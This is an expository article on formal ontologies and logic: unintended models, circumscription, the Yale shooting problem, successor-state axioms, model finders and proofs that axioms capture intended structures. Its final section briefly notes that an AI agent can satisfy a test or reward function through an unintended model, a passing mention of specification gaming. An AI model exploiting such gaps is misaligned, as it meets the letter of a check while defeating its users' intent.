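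Definitions are less useful when two computer systems exchange data without a person reading the comments. Loebe (2015), in *Ontological Semantics*, finds the usual approach to this circular, because engineers use ontologies to connect formal descriptions that may mean different things, but then compare the ontologies themselves by purely formal tests. A program relying on such a test could match the blocks theory with the company's theory and import Ann and Ben as blocks.

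Loebe proposes using a second semantics alongside the usual one. The second semantics assigns real entities of any kind to the symbols without first encoding those entities as sets. This lets an author state what a symbol is supposed to refer to, and existing reasoning programs still work. But readers must already understand the terms the author uses to identify those entities, so the difficulty that Barton and colleagues describe remains.

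### When the ambiguity matters

In pure mathematics, it usually doesn't matter which objects the words refer to. Gaifman (2004), in *Non-standard models in a broader perspective*, notes that isomorphic models count as the same interpretation there, and calls the search for what mathematical objects really are a wild goose chase. Putnam similarly says that mathematicians working in set theory want to know which sentences are true and do not need access to the sets themselves. He adds that this attitude works only if the models agree on every sentence. Isomorphic models always do, but set theory also has models that disagree about sentences its axioms leave undecided.

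Engineers can even benefit from the ambiguity. A proof that every finite tower has a top block also proves that every finite chain of command with the same structure ends with someone nobody reports to. A program that lists blocks from the bottom up can also list employees from the most senior down, and its author has no reason to rule out either use.

A robot that has to pick up the top block needs more than the theory. The theory identifies this block as the one with nothing on it, but when the theory is read as describing the company, that description fits Ann. Something such as a camera, a touch sensor or a printed label must connect the symbols to the blocks in front of the robot.

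Not every symbol needs its own connection to the world. Suppose sensors reliably detect the relation On and report that it holds of (a, b) and (b, t). The axioms then determine which objects are blocks and which is the table. Since only blocks are on things, a and b are blocks. Since each block is on exactly one thing and t is on nothing, t is not a block, so it must be the table. This is a small example of Newman's repair: once one relation has a definite meaning, statements about structure can settle the meaning of other symbols. The repair does not help with a word like Flawed, which the axioms do not tie closely enough to anything the sensors detect.

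The connection between a warehouse's records and its blocks can be wrong without causing any contradiction. If someone swaps the labels on two blocks that belong to different customers, the records still satisfy every axiom, but each customer receives the other's block.

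## Selecting preferred models instead of adding axioms

A warehouse robot needs axioms about what its actions do, such as "moving block x onto block y puts x on y". That axiom is false as stated, because the move fails if x is too heavy, something is already on y, or x is glued to the table, and nobody could list every exception. Computer scientist John McCarthy's *Circumscription* (1980) calls this the *qualification problem*. It illustrates the problem with a puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a small boat. A listener suggests walking upstream to a bridge, since the puzzle doesn't say there isn't one. When the person posing the puzzle rules out bridges, the listener suggests a helicopter.

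McCarthy restricts which models count instead of listing every exception. The specification's writer states that moving x onto y works unless something prevents it, and adds the obstacles worth mentioning. The program then considers only models in which something prevents a move only when the axioms require it. These are the *preferred models*, and a conclusion follows if it is true in all of them.

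McCarthy mentions three obstacles to moving one block onto another: one of the two objects is not a block, one of them has something on top, or the block being moved is too heavy. If the axioms establish that none of these applies to a and c, nothing prevents the move in any preferred model. The program can then conclude that moving a onto c will work, even though no axiom rules out other obstacles, such as glue.

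The drawback of selecting preferred models is that an old conclusion may no longer follow once a new fact is added. In ordinary logic, a further axiom only removes models, so every earlier conclusion still holds. Here it can also change which models are preferred. If someone adds that *a* is glued down and that glue prevents moves, the preferred models of the larger theory are ones that were not preferred before. Logicians call such reasoning *non-monotonic*. Unlike entailment, it can also lead from true axioms to a false conclusion, as it did here before anyone mentioned the glue.

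### The closed-world assumption

Databases rely on a simple version of this strategy. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 from Vancouver to Toulouse, a clerk concludes that the flight doesn't go there. Reiter (1977), in *On Closed World Data Bases*, called this the *closed-world assumption*. Whenever the database DB does not prove a basic fact P(c), one adds the negation of that fact:

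DB ∪ {¬P(c) : DB ⊬ P(c)}.

Suppose the blocks signature has the names a, b and t, and a database records only On(a, b) and On(b, t). Under the open-world reading that OWL uses, the other seven pairs are undecided, so with three objects On has 2⁷ = 128 possible extensions. The closed-world assumption adds the negations of those seven pairs, which leaves one possible extension.

Even so, "nothing is on a" does not follow. The added sentences state that a, b and t are not on a, but some object without a name might be. Reiter (1984), in *Towards a Logical Reconstruction of Relational Database Theory*, therefore listed two further assumptions that databases make:

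- *domain closure*: the named objects are the only ones, ∀x (x = a ∨ x = b ∨ x = t);
- *unique names*: different names refer to different objects, a ≠ b, a ≠ t and b ≠ t.

With all three assumptions, every model of the database has the same three objects in the same arrangement, up to isomorphism.

The closed-world assumption fails if the database records that a is on b or on the table t, without recording which. Neither On(a, b) nor On(a, t) follows from the database, so the assumption adds the negation of both, which contradicts the record. The resulting theory has no models. Reiter gives the same example in the form "P(a) or P(b)".

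He also proved that this cannot happen in a consistent *Horn* database, which contains only facts, rules with a single conclusion, and prohibitions such as "a and b are not on each other". To see why, we can describe each model over the named objects by the set of basic facts true in it. If the facts that all the models share include a rule's conditions, every model contains the rule's conclusion, so the conclusion is shared too. The shared facts therefore form a model themselves, which is the one the closed-world assumption selects. The database with "or" has one model containing only On(a, b) and another containing only On(a, t). These models share no facts, and a structure in which a is on nothing violates the record.

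### Least models and initial models

When a theory consists only of facts and rules, programmers can run it as a *logic program*. The model containing just the shared facts is its *least model*. Here is a program for "above", limited to blocks as before:

1. if x is on y, and y is a block, then x is above y;
2. if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z.

For a tower with a on b, b on c and c on the table, applying the rules once gives the pairs (a, b) and (b, c). Applying them again adds (a, c), and further applications add nothing. These are exactly the pairs the author meant. The three-block theory had 61 models when it used the same rules as ordinary axioms, along with the ban on anything being above itself. Choosing the least Above for each arrangement of On leaves the 13 intended models.

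Every pair in the least model comes from finitely many applications of the rules. So x is above y exactly when a finite chain of blocks leads from x down to y. The compactness theorem implies that first-order axioms cannot express this condition.

Keith Clark proposed a weaker, first-order substitute called *completion*, which turns each "if" in a program into "if and only if". Completing the program for "above" gives the definition in Rayan's exercise, which also allowed every block to be above every block, including itself. According to the textbook section *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, completion settles every basic fact when no fact depends on itself through the rules. Completion is less reliable when the rules are circular. From "p if not q" and "q if not p", it yields only that p and q have opposite truth values, and from "p if not p" it yields a contradiction.

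Selecting the least Above does not by itself remove the endless tower. An author could remove it by extending Above to tables and requiring every block to be above a table, but must impose this requirement after selecting the least relation. If the requirement is among the axioms from the start, the least relation that satisfies them all includes a pair for each unreachable block and the table, and the endless tower remains. If the author selects the least relation first, the unreachable blocks violate the requirement, which rules out the tower.

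Algebraic specification, a method that Joseph Goguen and others developed in the 1970s for describing data in programs, selects models in a similar way. The author gives some operations and some equations between them. Of all the structures that satisfy the equations, the *initial model* is the one that meets two conditions, known by the slogan "no junk, no confusion":

- no junk: every object is the value of some expression built from the operations;
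- no confusion: two expressions have the same value only if the equations entail that they do.

These conditions have the same effect as domain closure and unique names, but for infinitely many expressions at once. For example, a specification might have the operations *bare*, for a table with no blocks, and *add*, which puts a block on top of a tower. If it has no equations, its initial model consists of bare, add(bare), add(add(bare)) and so on, which are the towers of every finite height. An endless tower would be junk, because no expression denotes it. All initial models of a specification are isomorphic.

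The rule can also produce unwanted objects. Suppose the author adds an operation *remove*, with the equation remove(add(x)) = x, but forgets to specify what happens when there is no block to remove. No equation makes remove(bare) equal to an existing tower, so the initial model contains a new tower for remove(bare), another for remove(remove(bare)), and so on. Adding the equation remove(bare) = bare eliminates these extra towers.

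### Circumscription

Many useful axioms contain "or" and have no least model. McCarthy's *circumscription* requires only that a model be *minimal*. Let A(P) be the axioms, which contain the predicate P, and let A(Φ) be the same axioms with Φ in place of P. Circumscribing P adds

[A(Φ) ∧ ∀x (Φ(x) → P(x))] → ∀x (P(x) → Φ(x))

for every Φ. Suppose some Φ satisfies the axioms as well as P does, and applies only to things that P applies to. Then P applies to nothing beyond Φ, so nobody could shrink P any further without breaking the axioms. In terms of models, one compares structures that have the same domain and agree on every other symbol, and keeps those in which no smaller extension of P would do.

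McCarthy starts with the single axiom "a is a block or b is a block" and first takes Φ(x) to be x = a. This satisfies the axiom, so if a is a block, then a is the only block. Taking Φ(x) to be x = b gives the same result for b. Since at least one of them is a block, either a is the only block or b is. The closed-world assumption would have given a contradiction here.

If Φ can be any set, the formula is second-order. Circumscribing Above in its two rules then makes Above mean "connected by a finite chain of On", as the least model does. McCarthy instead wrote the formula as a first-order schema, with one instance for each Φ the language can express. For the axioms "0 is a number" and "the successor of a number is a number", the schema is essentially first-order induction, which admits non-standard numbers.

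McCarthy also warned that the results depend on which predicates the author uses. Suppose b is on the table and a is either on b or on the table. Minimising On keeps both arrangements, since a is on exactly one thing in each and neither set of pairs contains the other. But Cook and Liu's vocabulary has only "above", which relates blocks to blocks. A tower requires one such pair and two blocks on the table require none, so minimising "above" selects the arrangement with both blocks on the table. The known facts are the same in both cases, so the conclusion that a is on the table comes only from the choice of vocabulary.

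### The Yale shooting problem

Researchers hoped that circumscription would solve the *frame problem*, which arises when axioms describe change. An axiom may state that waking up makes John awake, but it does not imply that he is still awake after breakfast. That requires another axiom, and so does nearly every other combination of a fact and an event that leaves it unchanged. McCarthy's *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1986) instead proposed a single axiom stating that facts persist through events unless something is *abnormal*. Circumscription then keeps abnormalities to a minimum.

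Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, tested this idea on a story with three events. Someone loads a gun, waits, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. They were working at Yale, and the example became known as the Yale shooting problem. Its axioms are:

1. The person is alive in the starting situation S₀.
2. After any loading, the gun is loaded.
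3. If the gun is loaded when someone shoots, the person is dead afterwards, and the fact "alive" is abnormal with respect to that shot.
4. If a fact holds before an event and is not abnormal with respect to it, the fact still holds afterwards.

Nothing is supposed to happen during the wait, so the gun should stay loaded and the person should die. That is one preferred model, but there is another.

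| Situation | Intended model | Unintended model |
|---|---|---|
| S₀, at the start | alive | alive |
| S₁, after loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| S₂, after waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| S₃, after shooting | dead | alive |
| Abnormality | "alive" during the shot | "loaded" during the wait |

In the last column, the gun becomes unloaded for no apparent reason during the wait. This breaks no axiom, because axiom 4 allows a fact to stop holding if it is abnormal.

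Every model of this story has at least one abnormality. If the gun is loaded in S₂, axiom 3 makes "alive" abnormal during the shot. If it isn't, axiom 4 makes "loaded" abnormal during the wait, because the gun was loaded in S₁. Each model in the table has only one of these abnormalities, and neither model's set of abnormalities contains the other's, so both models are minimal. Counting abnormalities instead of comparing sets doesn't separate the models either, because each has one. The program can conclude that the person is alive in S₂, but not whether the person is alive or dead in S₃.

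Hanks and McDermott found the same two outcomes in two other non-monotonic logics and in a different formalism for time, so circumscription alone is not at fault. Ties are not always a fault. If Quakers are normally pacifists and Republicans normally are not, a program should not decide whether a Quaker who is a Republican is a pacifist. Two rules conflict in that example, but in the shooting problem the conflict is between two uses of one rule, that facts normally persist. Assuming that the gun stays loaded leads to an abnormality during the shot, and assuming that the person stays alive lets us reason backwards to an abnormality during the wait.

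### Preferring later changes

People who hear the story reason forwards in time. They assume that nothing odd happens during the wait, then work out what the shot does. Yoav Shoham turned this into a selection rule, *chronological minimisation*, which prefers models in which changes happen as late as possible. His *Chronological ignorance* also develops a related logic that prefers models in which less is known about earlier times.

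*The Logic of Persistence* (Kautz, 1986) gives a similar rule. A model M₁ is at least as good as M₂ if, for every change in M₁, M₂ contains either the same change or an earlier change that M₁ lacks. In the intended model of the shooting, the person dies, but the other model contains an earlier change that the intended model lacks, the unloading of the gun. The intended model contains neither the unloading nor an earlier change that the other model lacks. The intended model is therefore strictly better, and the program infers that the person dies.

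Kautz gave an example where the rule fails. He parks his car in the morning, and later looks out of his office window and sees that it is gone. Because the rule puts changes as late as possible, the program concludes that the car vanished just before he looked, though a thief might have taken it five minutes after he parked. Kautz concluded that the rule used time as a substitute for causation, and that a full solution needed a theory of causes. The rule may also leave no preferred model. If we know only that the car will disappear at some time, every model is worse than one in which it disappears later.

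Another example, the "murder mystery" in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, reverses the order of the shooting and the wait. It doesn't state whether the gun was loaded. Someone fires the gun at Fred, then waits, and Fred is dead afterwards. The obvious explanation is that the gun was loaded. Plain minimisation of abnormality cannot establish this, because it also allows models in which Fred died during the wait without a cause. Chronological minimisation does worse because it favours later changes, so it selects the models in which the gun was empty and Fred died during the wait.

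### Successor-state axioms

In 1991 Reiter returned to ordinary first-order axioms. For each fact that can change, the author lists the events that make it true and the events that make it false, and combines them in one *successor-state axiom*. Write result(e, s) for the situation that follows event e in situation s. For a fact F,

F(result(e, s)) ↔ γ⁺(e, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(e, s)).

Here γ⁺ describes when e makes F true and γ⁻ describes when e makes F false. So F holds after an event exactly when the event made it true, or it held before and the event did not make it false. If only loading loads a gun and only unloading empties it, the axiom for "loaded" is

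Loaded(result(e, s)) ↔ e = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ e ≠ unload).

In this story nothing brings the dead back to life, and only a shot from a loaded gun kills:

Alive(result(e, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(e = shoot ∧ Loaded(s)).

The Yale shooting problem now has one answer. After the loading, the gun is loaded. Unique names for events ensure that waiting is not unloading, so the gun stays loaded. The person is alive until the shot and dead after it. In the murder mystery, waiting cannot kill, so the shot must have killed the person, which requires a loaded gun. Both conclusions follow by ordinary deduction, so they still hold when more facts are added. The method also needs fewer axioms. With 100 facts and 50 events, it uses 100 successor-state axioms, while writing a separate axiom for every fact that each event leaves unchanged could take nearly 5,000.

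The axioms also give a better result for the stolen car. Suppose the car can leave the car park only by being driven away or stolen, and the author knows that twenty events have occurred since the morning but not which ones. The axioms entail that at least one of those events was a theft or a drive, but they don't determine when it happened.

These axioms rest on the assumption, much like the closed-world assumption, that the author has listed every way a fact can change. If someone later discovers that dropping the gun also empties it, the author has to rewrite the axiom for "loaded", because a separate axiom for the new effect would contradict it. Indirect effects make the lists harder to compile. In a theory with locations, pushing block b across the table also moves every block stacked on it, and the author must include all these effects in the axiom for locations. Reiter acknowledged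 such limits with the word "sometimes" in his paper's title.

### Proving that a rule selects the intended models

Minimising abnormality worked on simple examples but failed on the Yale shooting problem. Chronological minimisation solved that problem but failed on the stolen car problem. Testing a rule on more examples could not show that it was safe, so Erik Sandewall, in *Features and Fluents, Volume I* (1994), looked for proofs instead. He first defined the intended models of a problem separately from any selection rule, as the histories in which facts persist unless an event changes them. A rule's *range of applicability* is the set of problems for which it selects exactly the intended models.

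To find that range, he sorted problems into classes by their assumptions about events and about what the reasoner knows. *The Range of Applicability of Nonmonotonic Logics for the Inertia Problem* (1993) identifies one such class for each of several existing logics and proves that the logic gives exactly the intended conclusions for problems in that class.

A proof for chronological minimisation is short if the class is narrow enough. Suppose that

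- the description gives the complete starting state and every event in order;
- the axioms determine exactly which facts each event must change in a given state;
- the description contains no observations of later states.

In the intended history, facts change only when the axioms force them to. Any other model agrees with this history until the first event where they differ, so the axioms force the same changes in both at that event. The other model must therefore contain those changes and at least one more. This makes it strictly worse, so the intended history is the only preferred model.

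The Yale shooting problem belongs to this class once its description states whether the gun was loaded at the start. The stolen car problem does not, because its description omits the theft and includes a later observation. The murder mystery problem does not either, because the state of the gun is unknown.

A technique that Sandewall (2024) calls *filtering* can solve the murder mystery. The program first ignores the observation that the victim is dead and selects the history with the fewest changes for each possible starting state. The victim dies in the history that starts with a loaded gun and survives in the one that starts with an empty gun. The program then uses the observation to eliminate the history with the empty gun. The requirement that every block be above a table needed the same order of steps.

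Another logic, PMON, covers the broader class K–IA, in which the reasoner's information is correct and facts change only through events. Doherty (1996) reports in *PMON+* that researchers had assessed PMON as correct for that class, and that PMON's circumscription axiom reduces to a first-order formula. When such a reduction exists, the selection rule amounts to an extra axiom that a program can compute from the description.

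Preferences among models can often be stated as axioms themselves. In his *Comments on Shoham thesis draft* (1986), McCarthy wrote that every such preference he knew of could be stated as an axiom in higher-order logic. Lifschitz (1987), in *Circumscriptive Theories*, put the choice of what to minimise into the knowledge base, as axioms alongside those about the subject. A selection rule written this way is part of the specification, and it can still admit unintended models or exclude intended ones. Minimising abnormality admits a model in which the gun unloads itself, and preferring later changes excludes models in which a theft happens in the morning. Hanks and McDermott had concluded from the shooting problem that "the real theory of reasoning is the minimality criterion", and that someone has to justify that criterion on other grounds before writing it as an axiom.

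Sandewall's proofs supply part of that justification, but they compare the selected models with a formal definition of the intended ones, which someone also has to write. If that definition leaves out theft, the proof is still valid, but in a warehouse with thieves the program will keep concluding that a stolen block is on its shelf.

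## How unintended models are found and removed

People rarely think to rule out two blocks each standing on top of the other until they see a model in which this happens. Authors therefore often use a program to generate models of a theory and show them to someone who knows the subject. If that person says a model could never occur, the author adds an axiom to exclude it. Authors also describe situations that do occur and ask the program for a model of each. If there is none, some axiom is too strong and the author has to weaken it. The author then repeats these checks on the changed theory. In practice, the checking stops when nobody has any more objections, which may be well before the theory is right.

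### How a program finds models

A *finite model finder* searches for models with a given number of objects. Stephen and Hahmann describe the usual method in *Model-Finding for Externally Verifying FOL Ontologies*. The method works as follows for the first two axioms about blocks and a model size of three objects.

1. The program creates a true-or-false variable for each basic fact. Block and Table need three each and On needs nine, which makes 15.
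2. It writes out each axiom for every choice of objects. "Only blocks are on things" gives nine conditions, such as "if a is on b, then a is a block", and "no block is a table" gives three.
3. It passes the conditions to a *SAT solver*, a program that looks for values of such variables that satisfy every condition. Each solution is a model.
4. If there is no solution, it adds an object and starts again.

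Of the 32,768 combinations of values for the 15 variables, 1,000 are models. Many of these are uninformative, such as the one in which there are no blocks or tables and nothing is on anything. An author can get more informative models by adding a temporary condition, such as "there is a block, but no block is on a table". The solver might then return the loop, or a block hanging in the air.

If a search finds no unintended models up to some size, larger ones may still exist. For example, if an author forbids circles of every length up to ten, a circle of eleven blocks is still possible, and only a search with at least eleven objects can find it. No algorithm can determine in general how far to search, and a search of finite models will never find the endless tower.

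Searches also get much harder as the number of objects grows. With 20 objects, the relation On needs 20² = 400 variables. An axiom containing "there is" can need many more. For example, the axiom that a block above another is either directly on it or has a block in between makes the program choose an in-between block for each pair. This choice works like a three-place relation, so it adds 20³ = 8,000 variables. Earlier researchers had rarely found models with more than 20 objects for first-order ontologies.

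Stephen and Hahmann made larger searches possible by removing definitions. If an "if and only if" axiom defines a relation and no other axiom uses it, the program can drop the relation, find a model of the rest, and then work out which objects the relation holds between. They tried this with two model finders on 2,920 problems that combined two ontologies of space with facts sampled from map data. In one setting with 30 objects, removing five relations cut the search from over eight hours to 16 seconds. The largest models had 120 objects and took about as long to find as models with 40 objects had taken before.

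In the second ontology, the program was slower when every defined relation was removed than when none were, because it had to replace each fact about a removed relation with a long definition. Both ontologies also contain many definitions, so ontologies with fewer may benefit less from removing them. Larger searches still help authors find omitted models, because authors can include real data in a search to check whether the axioms allow situations that are known to occur.

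### What people see in the models

Kamps used a model finder to repair Hage's theory of organizations after only three of its 21 theorems turned out to follow from the axioms. The theory compares organizations on eight variables, such as centralization and production. With two organizations and two possible values for each variable, there were 65,536 interpretations, of which 5,398 were models.

Kamps first tried weakening the theorems, for example from "more centralized organizations are more stratified" to "at least as stratified". This made three more theorems provable but left 15 unproved. He then treated the counterexamples as unintended models and added the converse of each axiom, so that more stratification brings more production and vice versa. All 21 theorems now followed, and Hage later confirmed that he had meant the axioms this way.

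The new axioms left 258 models. In 256 of them, the two organizations are equal on all eight variables, so the axioms are true only because there is no difference for them to apply to. In the other two, the organizations differ on all eight. No model contains organizations that differ, for example, in centralization but not in production, so Hage's eight variables now act as a single variable. Kamps concluded that the axioms were too strong. Hage had approved the reading of each axiom, but only inspecting the models showed how much the axioms excluded together.

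Benevides, Guizzardi and colleagues (2010), in *Validating Modal Aspects of OntoUML Conceptual Models*, generate models from diagrams in OntoUML, a version of the software engineering notation UML with stricter rules about kinds of things. They translate each diagram into Alloy, a specification language with its own model finder, the Alloy Analyzer. The user sets a *scope*, the largest number of objects of each type that the Analyzer may use. The Analyzer avoids searching through isomorphic copies of the same model.

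Their example describes people, their hearts and brains, and the schools they attend. People are living or dead, and the living are children, teenagers or adults. Each model contains several snapshots: the present, and possibly some past moments, future moments and moments that might have happened but did not. The first model they discuss was of little interest because it showed only an organization closing down, so they asked for one with one person, two hearts, a school, and one snapshot of each kind. In this model, a woman is dead in the past and an adult in the present, and may become a child in the future.

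OntoUML had no way to put the phases of life in order, so Benevides and colleagues added the order to the Alloy version. In the next model, the woman keeps her brain but gets a different heart, which they accepted because she might have had a transplant. Their new rules also prevent a child in one snapshot from being an adult in the next, which excludes some real lives if the snapshots can be many years apart. This one invented diagram shows how the method works, but not how many errors it would catch in practice.

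Researchers who simulated diagrams in this way noticed that some errors recur. *Is It a Fleet or a Collection of Ships?* calls a recurrent, error-prone modelling decision an *anti-pattern*.

*Ontological Anti-Patterns* (Sales and Guizzardi, 2017) catalogues diagram structures that follow all the rules of the notation but tend to admit unintended situations, along with some that exclude intended ones. Sales and Guizzardi collected these structures by simulating diagrams. A modeller can use such a catalogue to look for risky structures before generating any models. A match is only a reason to check. For example, any relation between things of the same type might run in a circle, which is wrong for "is on" but fine for "knows".

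### Testing what follows from the axioms

Nobody can inspect enough models to judge an ontology with thousands of axioms, so authors also test which sentences follow from it. A *competency question* is a question that the ontology must be able to answer. Katsumi and Grüninger, in *Theorem Proving in the Ontology Lifecycle*, express each one as a sentence Φ that should follow from the ontology T together with a description Σ of the case at hand:

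T ∪ Σ ⊨ Φ.

For the blocks, a competency question might be "If there are blocks, is one of them on a table?" The first two axioms fail this test because they admit the loop.

This method finds only the gaps that someone has thought to ask about. In *Automatic White-Box Testing of First-Order Logic Ontologies*, Álvez, Hermo and colleagues (2017) describe a program that generates tests from the axioms themselves. They used it on Adimen-SUMO, a first-order version of the large general ontology SUMO, in which an earlier set of competency questions had revealed no defects. For an axiom of the form "if A, then B", one test is the sentence "A is never true". If a theorem prover can derive this sentence, the axiom never applies to anything, and the ontology probably contains a mistake. They call this a *falsity-test*, because the sentence should not follow. The matching *truth-test* is the sentence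 "A is sometimes true".

One axiom in Adimen-SUMO made any two members of the same brood siblings, and another stated that nothing is its own sibling. But the variables for the "two" members could refer to the same animal, which would then be its own sibling, so the axioms implied that no brood has any members. Álvez and colleagues corrected the first axiom by requiring the two members to be different.

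The tests covered Adimen-SUMO, two versions of DOLCE (an ontology of very general categories), and a set of axioms from a computer-checked proof of the Kepler conjecture about packing balls.

| Ontology | Falsity-tests | Proved | Main faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| KIF-DOLCE | 2,138 | 112 | no possible world can exist |
| CASL-DOLCE | 1,266 | 30 | harmless redundancy |
| Kepler proof | 37,698 | 581 | harmless redundancy |
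| Adimen-SUMO 2.4 | 7,996 | 7,991 | wrong axioms and typing errors |
| Adimen-SUMO 2.6 | 8,010 | 0 | none |

The prover derived nearly all the falsity-tests for Adimen-SUMO 2.4 from 96 of its 7,420 axioms, which suggests that the theory was contradictory or close to it. Álvez and colleagues needed nine rounds of testing and correction to reach version 2.6, in which they corrected 21 typing errors and 17 wrong axioms and removed redundant material. The prover derived no falsity-test from version 2.6 within its ten-minute limit, and it derived 84% of the truth-tests. Those proofs used about half of the axioms, so the tests provide little evidence about the other half.

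KIF-DOLCE shows why it is not enough to prove that a theory has a model. The ontology is organized around possible worlds, and a theorem prover had established that it was consistent. But its axioms entail that there are no possible worlds, so naming one produces a contradiction. Katsumi and Grüninger had warned of such cases in 2010, giving the example of a process ontology whose only models contain no processes.

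Falsity-tests are good at finding axioms that are too strong, but they do not find missing ones, because a theory with fewer axioms has fewer consequences. The first two axioms about blocks would pass because neither "there are no blocks" nor "nothing is on anything" follows from them, so the tests would not reveal the loop.

A contradictory theory has no models, so it excludes every intended one. Model finders can seldom show that a large theory is free of contradictions, because its models are usually huge or infinite. In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues search for contradictions instead. Their program picks a symbol, collects axioms that seem to define it and the symbols related to it, and gives a theorem prover a few seconds to derive a contradiction. In a version of SUMO with 55,588 formulas, it found 67 different contradictory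 sets of axioms. All of them contained the same faulty definition of the union of two sets, which used "instance" where it should have used "member". After removing that axiom, they found no more contradictions, though a short search of selected axioms cannot prove that none remain.

### Proving that the models are the right ones

Michael Grüninger's group at the University of Toronto tries to establish what all the models of an ontology look like. They first describe the required structures using well-understood mathematics, such as orderings or graphs. Then they prove a *representation theorem*, which has two halves:

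- every required structure is isomorphic to a model of the axioms;
- every model of the axioms is isomorphic to a required structure.

Unintended models can be ruled out by proving that the models of the axioms are exactly the intended structures. The first half of the proof shows that every intended structure satisfies the axioms, so none is omitted. The second half shows that every model is an intended structure. Unlike a search, the proof covers models of every size. For example, Cook and Liu proved that the finite models of their axioms are exactly the finite arrangements of blocks.

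Proving such a theorem by hand takes a lot of work, so Katsumi and Grüninger break the mathematical description into separate properties and give these to a theorem prover one at a time. For example, if the required structures contain an ordering, the prover must show that the corresponding relation in the ontology is transitive.

They used this method on an extension to the Process Specification Language, an international standard for exchanging descriptions of manufacturing processes. A process in this language can run in several ways, which the language represents as branches of a tree. In their example, step A comes first and step E comes last. Between them comes either F alone, or B followed by C and D in either order.

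Sometimes the prover derives something that should not follow. When Katsumi and Grüninger checked their extension for consistency, the prover found a contradiction. The fault was in the existing standard, though they had at first expected it to be in the new axioms. A definition in the standard entailed that nothing is in the same tree as the tree's first step, not even that step itself. Nobody had noticed until the extension required something to be in the same tree as the first step. An unwanted proof can also mean that the requirement is wrong and the axioms are right, though Katsumi and Grüninger did not encounter such a case.

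A failed proof is harder to interpret. A complete theorem prover will eventually find a proof if there is one, but it may run forever if there is none. If it has found nothing after an hour, it might need another minute, or the sentence might not follow from the axioms. Katsumi and Grüninger recommend first checking whether the requirement is stated correctly, since this usually takes less work than checking the axioms.

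In one case the requirement itself was wrong. A relation in the ontology links occurrences of the same step on different branches, such as C before D in one run and C after D in another. The prover failed to show that two linked occurrences never belong to the same run, because they had forgotten that the relation also links each occurrence to itself. Once they added that the two occurrences must be different, the proof succeeded without any change to the axioms. The axiom about siblings had the same mistake, so it is worth checking for whenever a sentence is meant to be about two different things.

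In another case, the axioms and the requirement were both right, but the prover did not find the proof until Katsumi and Grüninger added two statements they had already proved. They also sped up proofs by leaving out axioms that seemed irrelevant, but a proof attempt can fail if it needs one of those axioms.

A third failure led them to change their requirements. They could not prove that a certain relation was transitive, and came to believe that it was not, because the standard allows an unusual kind of tree. They had planned for the extension to cover every tree in the standard, but they decided that transitivity mattered more, excluded the unusual trees, and obtained the proof. The axioms are correct under the revised requirement, although the excluded trees are omitted models under the original one.

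When a theorem prover fails to prove a sentence, a model finder can sometimes show, by finding a counterexample, that the sentence does not follow from the specification. Kamps points out that the counterexample usually makes the reason obvious. If all the counterexamples are infinite, however, both programs may fail.

### Three grades of correctness

The mathematical description and the ontology often use different vocabularies, so their structures cannot be isomorphic. Aameri and Grüninger (2015), in *A New Look at Ontology Correctness*, compare them through a function μ that takes each model of the ontology to a required structure. They distinguish three grades:

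- an ontology is *interpretably correct* if every model corresponds to a required structure, even if some required structures are left out;
- it is *faithfully correct* if, in addition, every required structure corresponds to at least one model;
- it is *verifiably correct* if the models and the required structures correspond one to one.

The correspondence must come from definitions that translate one vocabulary into the other. An arbitrary pairing would show only that both sides have the same number of structures. Newman made a similar objection to Russell.

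One example concerns objects and qualities, where each object has exactly one quality of a given kind, such as its position in space. Geometry has a suitable theory if "object" is translated as "point", "quality" as "line" and "has" as "lies on". The general theory of points and lines is too weak, because it allows a point to lie on several lines. Adding the axiom that each point lies on exactly one line makes the theory verifiably correct.

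With two objects and two qualities, there are 2 × 2 = 4 required structures, and the grades are easy to compare.

| Theory | Models | Required structures covered | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| points can lie on any lines | 16 | 4 of 4 | none, as 12 models are unintended |
| each point lies on exactly one line | 4 | 4 of 4 | verifiably correct |
| the same, and any point may be Red | 16 | 4 of 4 | faithfully correct |
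| the same without Red, and no two points share a line | 2 | 2 of 4 | interpretably correct |

The loosely constrained relation Above had a similar effect to Red. If the required structures record only which block is on which, the three-block theory with 61 models is faithfully correct, and adding the axiom that fixed the meaning of Above makes it verifiably correct.

Faithful correctness is enough for someone who only wants to know which sentences follow from a theory. But in some applications, the models are the results. Aameri and Grüninger give the example of scheduling, where each model of the constraints is a schedule. A planner using a faithfully correct theory could therefore receive the same schedule many times.

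Interpretable correctness permits theories that are much too strong. For instance, some researchers have used the real numbers as a theory of time. This theory excludes time that advances in separate steps, even if the application requires only that moments come in some order. Aameri and Grüninger therefore prefer theories that match the requirements exactly.

### Where the requirements come from

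All these methods compare the axioms with something a person supplied, such as a verdict on a model, a list of questions or a mathematical description. They work best when that material is independent of the axioms. Katsumi and Grüninger discovered their mistake about linked occurrences because they had made it in the requirement but not in the axioms. If they had made it in both, the proof could have succeeded and the mistake would have remained. So it helps if someone who didn't write the axioms writes the questions or judges the models.

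Even a representation theorem can leave unintended models in place if it uses the wrong mathematical description. Suppose an author who has equal cubes in mind describes arrangements of blocks as *forests*, a standard notion in graph theory. In a forest, each block is on one thing and no block is above itself, but several blocks can be on the same block. The theory with 16 models for three blocks matches this description exactly, and the author could prove it for any finite number of blocks. The proof would be correct, but the author meant only 13 of those models. Anyone who draws the other three will see two cubes side by side on a third.

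## Programs and proofs that satisfy the wrong specification

The three arrangements with two cubes side by side on a third do little harm to a program that only draws conclusions. Its conclusions must hold in all 16 models of the theory, so the extra three only stop it from concluding that no block ever has two blocks on it. But a program that has to choose an arrangement and send it to a robot arm needs only one model. If it picks one of the unwanted three, it has met the specification, and the arm tries to balance two cubes on top of one.

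A program, circuit design or plan passes if it satisfies its specification, even if it is an unintended model. A sorting program, for example, computes one function from inputs to outputs, and it passes if that function satisfies the specification. The same applies to an AI agent that has to meet a test or a reward function.

Omitted models have the opposite effect. The mistaken axiom "some block is on a block" leads a reasoning program to a false conclusion. A program that chooses arrangements loses only one option, and every arrangement it chooses is acceptable.

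| Use of the theory | It admits unintended models | It omits intended models |
|---|---|---|
| drawing conclusions | some true conclusions are missing | some conclusions can be false |
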